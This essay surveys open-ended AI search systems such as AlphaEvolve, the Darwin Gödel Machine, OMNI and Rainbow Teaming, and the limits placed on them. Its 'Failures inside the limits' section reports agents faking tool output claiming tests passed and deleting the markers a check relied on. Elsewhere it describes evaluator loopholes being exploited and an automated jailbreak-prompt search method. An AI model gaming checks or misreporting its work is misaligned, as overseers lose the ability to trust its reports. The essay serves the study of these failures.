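Several existing systems combine openness and control by applying them to different parts. They leave a search free but fix something around it, such as the test that scores each result, the available actions or the sandbox it runs in. Ecoffet and colleagues saw a tension between control and creativity. Defenders of these designs can accept that tension and still deny that more control always means less creativity. Their position depends on whether the limits hold and how much they reduce what the search can find.

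### A free search with a fixed scorer

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that searches for better computer programs. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and gives it a score. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Take some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts.
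2. Ask a language model to change them.
3. Run each changed program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Add the best working programs to the database.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database balances high scores against variety in features such as program length. This preserves some programs that could lead to better ones but that a search for the highest score alone would discard.

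The search can also improve its own methods. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution instead of stating one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One compute-heavy call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates, each needing little compute.

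Google DeepMind tested the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs.

People can trust that method without having foreseen it, because anyone can check the algebra. This is a good reply to the safety argument's premise that people cannot check what they cannot foresee, at least for results that an exact test can settle. But AlphaEvolve is open-ended only in the methods it can find, and on any single problem it has nothing left to find once it reaches the best possible score.

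### Agents that rewrite their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once described a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and some software that lets it run commands and edit files. Each round has these steps:

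1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

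After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The researchers also ran restricted versions. The Polyglot figures below come from only 50 tasks, on which the starting agent scored 14.0 per cent, so they cannot be compared with the 30.7 per cent on the full test.

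| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without open-ended exploration, in the last row, made almost no progress, but it is a weak comparison because one bad change handicaps every later agent. The second row is a fairer comparison, and exploration still added about ten points on SWE-bench. Two of the final agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. More runs would strengthen the evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7 per cent, but give a single figure for each restricted version.

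The gain was 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search but 16.5 on the full test, so part of it was probably luck or a fit to those particular tasks. Some changes also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, similar model swaps gave gains of only about one point.

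Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not change the language model's weights, the tests or the rules for choosing parents, and they ran in a sandbox with time limits and restricted web access. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended process would also change its tasks instead of tying improvement to one objective.

### Choosing tasks by human interest

A search that invents its own tasks needs a way to choose among them. Learning progress, meaning how fast an agent's success rate is changing, rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard. But an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, such as new arrangements of cutlery. Agents also find superficial ways to score well on formulas for novelty. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, because it had been trained on a great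 deal of writing about what interests or bores people.

OMNI weights each task by learning progress, then multiplies the weight by 0.001 if a language model labels the task boring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collecting six pieces of wood and collecting seven each have a weight of 0.3, and making a stone pickaxe has a weight of 0.2. Learning progress alone would give the pickaxe 25 per cent of the practice. If the language model labels both wood tasks boring, the pickaxe gets 99.7 per cent.

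The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring variations and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

| How the system chose tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
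| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI worked nearly as well as a version that used the researchers' labels. But those labels defined which tasks were interesting, and the researchers had designed the boring ones to be repetitive. The experiment could therefore show that ignoring dull tasks helps, but it couldn't measure the harm from skipping tasks that only look dull.

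*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to tasks that nobody had listed. A language model proposes a new task based on similar ones that agents have already mastered or failed. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the condition that ends an attempt. The system compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. An agent that has mastered a similar task trains on the new one, and further code checks whether it succeeded. If the agent fails, the system revises the task, for instance by removing obstacles, and eventually stores it as a failure if revision doesn't help.

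In one run, the agents completed 16 tasks and failed six. One completed task, crossing a bridge with both gaps and moving segments, combined two earlier tasks. Versions without the archive or the interest checks produced less varied tasks. OMNI-EPIC also produced more tasks that counted as new, interesting and solved, but a language model judged which were interesting, so that result partly measures agreement between models. Like POET, the system trained a specialist for each task, so it didn't show that any one agent had become more general.

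### Failures inside the limits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's language model sometimes wrote fake tool output, such as a report that all tests had passed, when it had not run any tool. Zhang and colleagues used the system itself to look for a remedy. Their software added markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, and a check treated tool use as invented if the model's own text contained those markers.

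One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the problem. Another got a perfect score after only two changes by removing the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see it. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the system, says in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the record of every change made the gaming easy to catch, but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

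No agent escaped the sandbox or altered the scorer. But the scorer relied on evidence from code that the agents could edit, so they could still change what it measured.

AlphaEvolve exploited a different gap, between what a problem requires and what its evaluator can test. A problem may require that a function never be negative, but the evaluator can test only a limited number of points. If it tested only whole numbers, it would accept cos(2πx), which equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system exploited loopholes of this kind, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". An exact check would close the gap, but not every problem has one.

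OMNI-EPIC's success checks were even less reliable. In a study, 50 participants agreed with them 72.7 per cent of the time. Errors can accumulate in such a system because new tasks build on earlier ones that the archive may wrongly list as mastered.

### What the limits cost

A search with a fixed scorer can discover only what the scorer can evaluate. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify. Even within mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when small improvements did not raise the score smoothly. In one problem about touching cylinders, scoring the distances between cylinders guided the search better than counting how many touched. They also thought AlphaEvolve was the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. AI systems have since solved some such problems, but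 a proof checker still determined whether they had succeeded.

An automated search sometimes needs human hints as well as a score. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. In a Nikodym set, every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The system's first solutions left out a number of points roughly proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that a solution leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, and it soon found one. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 94,000 omitted points to just over a million. The evaluator had not changed, so the hint evidently helped the search get past a point where it had been stuck with the score alone.

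Writing a good scorer can also take a long time. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These experts do part of the exploration themselves, because they learn what they want by seeing the system's unsatisfactory answers.

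Relying on a human sense of interest also has a less visible drawback. Advocates of novelty search argued that important stepping stones often look unpromising, and a model trained on human writing may judge them as poorly as people do. OMNI cuts the weight of a task that the model labels boring to a thousandth, whereas OMNI-EPIC discards the task. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of discoveries will take the model's judgements beyond what people have written, but they leave this for future research. Researchers could reserve a small share of a system's practice for tasks that the model rejects, and measure how often those tasks later prove useful.

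Tighter limits can improve what a search finds. Georgiev and colleagues wanted a method that worked for problems of every size, and they got better results when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small cases. Less data apparently encouraged simpler and more general ideas.

### Searching for weaknesses

Open-ended search can also make other systems safer by finding faults their developers missed. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that cause a language model to give unsafe answers. They made a grid with ten kinds of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. One model adapted an existing prompt to suit a different square, and the target model answered it. If a third model judged this answer less safe than the one produced by the prompt already in that square, the new prompt replaced the old one.

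After 2,000 rounds against a small Llama 2 model, about 92 per cent of the 100 prompts in the grid succeeded. A version that ignored earlier prompts found fewer successful ones, so stepping stones helped here too. The researchers then trained the target model to refuse 1,200 of the collected prompts. The success rate on 300 held-back prompts fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, with little change in the model's general abilities.

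When Samvelyan and colleagues ran a new search against the retrained model, however, the success rate was 39 per cent. The new search adapted to the model's defences and showed that the problem remained, whereas a fixed test would have made it look almost solved. This is a strong reason to include open-ended search in safety testing. They expected further rounds of searching and retraining to help more.

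People chose the grid's categories, so it has no square for harms that nobody listed. The method's automatic evaluators can also be wrong. In a cybersecurity version, an automatic evaluator counted every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80 and 94 per cent. The same search could help attackers, since about half of the prompts' effectiveness carried over to other models. Developers get the safety benefit only if they search before attackers do and act on what they find.

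### Self-improvement in 2026

Later systems have loosened some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), *Live-SWE-Agent* changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that *Hyperagents* lets a system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that this brought gains across several domains.

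At Google, improvements from AlphaEvolve feed back into the models that run it. In 2025 it sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. People still approve these uses, and an earlier chip change had to pass a strict check that the new circuit did the same job as the old one. The 2026 account lists many successes but no cases in which an evaluator failed.

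Sakana AI has been more open about failures. In 2026 it founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Sakana AI plans to build models designed for agents, use them to automate research, and then have agents write and test the code of their own underlying models. It wants to do this with modest computing power, and its earlier system ShinkaEvolve solved optimization problems with only 150 trial programs.

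The company says its self-improving systems have drifted from the conditions they were built for, passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and found shortcuts around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem of self-improvement. heise online's *AIs that program themselves* reports that the company has promised to publish negative results and build in safety mechanisms that others can verify. These commitments are useful, but they don't show that the mechanisms work. The company also wants systems that ultimately act in the physical world, where a sandbox offers much less protection.

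Outsiders know less about the largest companies. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) describes firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic as working towards self-improving AI while warning of its dangers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that nobody has yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, but that it could let AI systems drive their own development faster than institutions can respond. If so, limits that depend on people keeping up would be among the first to fail.

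### Which limits survive more capable systems

An exact check of a complete requirement doesn't get weaker as the system producing the answers gets stronger, just as a false proof remains false no matter what produced it. This assumes that the requirement states what people want and that the checking software has no faults. A stronger system is more likely to find a mistake in the requirement or the software.

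Benchmarks and sampled tests are much less secure, because a longer search is more likely to find their loopholes. As an invented example, suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets a perfect score by exploiting a loophole. A search that tries 80 candidates has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one, while a search that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one. If the search favours high scores, it will then keep that candidate and build on it. Language models used as judges have the same weakness, and they may not improve fast enough to compensate.

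Restricting a system to a narrow set of actions, as with a Go program, can contain it however skilled it becomes. Systems that write general-purpose code have no such restriction, so containing them depends on the sandbox, and the break-ins of 2026 showed that test boundaries can fail through simple configuration errors. Zhang and colleagues attributed the safety of their 2025 experiments partly to sandboxing and partly to the limitations of the models they used, but model limitations already provide less protection than they did then.

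People could review every change in an archive of 80 or 150 agents. But the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem exchanged 2.7 million messages, which would take one person more than five years to read at one a minute without sleep. Automated monitors can read faster, but safety then depends on the monitors.

Researchers also remove some limits. Zhang and colleagues proposed making the rules of their search editable in future work, and *Hyperagents* has since made part of the improvement process editable. OMNI-EPIC writes worlds for a single physics simulator, but Faldor and colleagues want later versions to download, modify or write any simulator they need. Each change would allow a wider search, so designers may keep a limit that restricts discovery only as long as they are willing to accept less capable systems.
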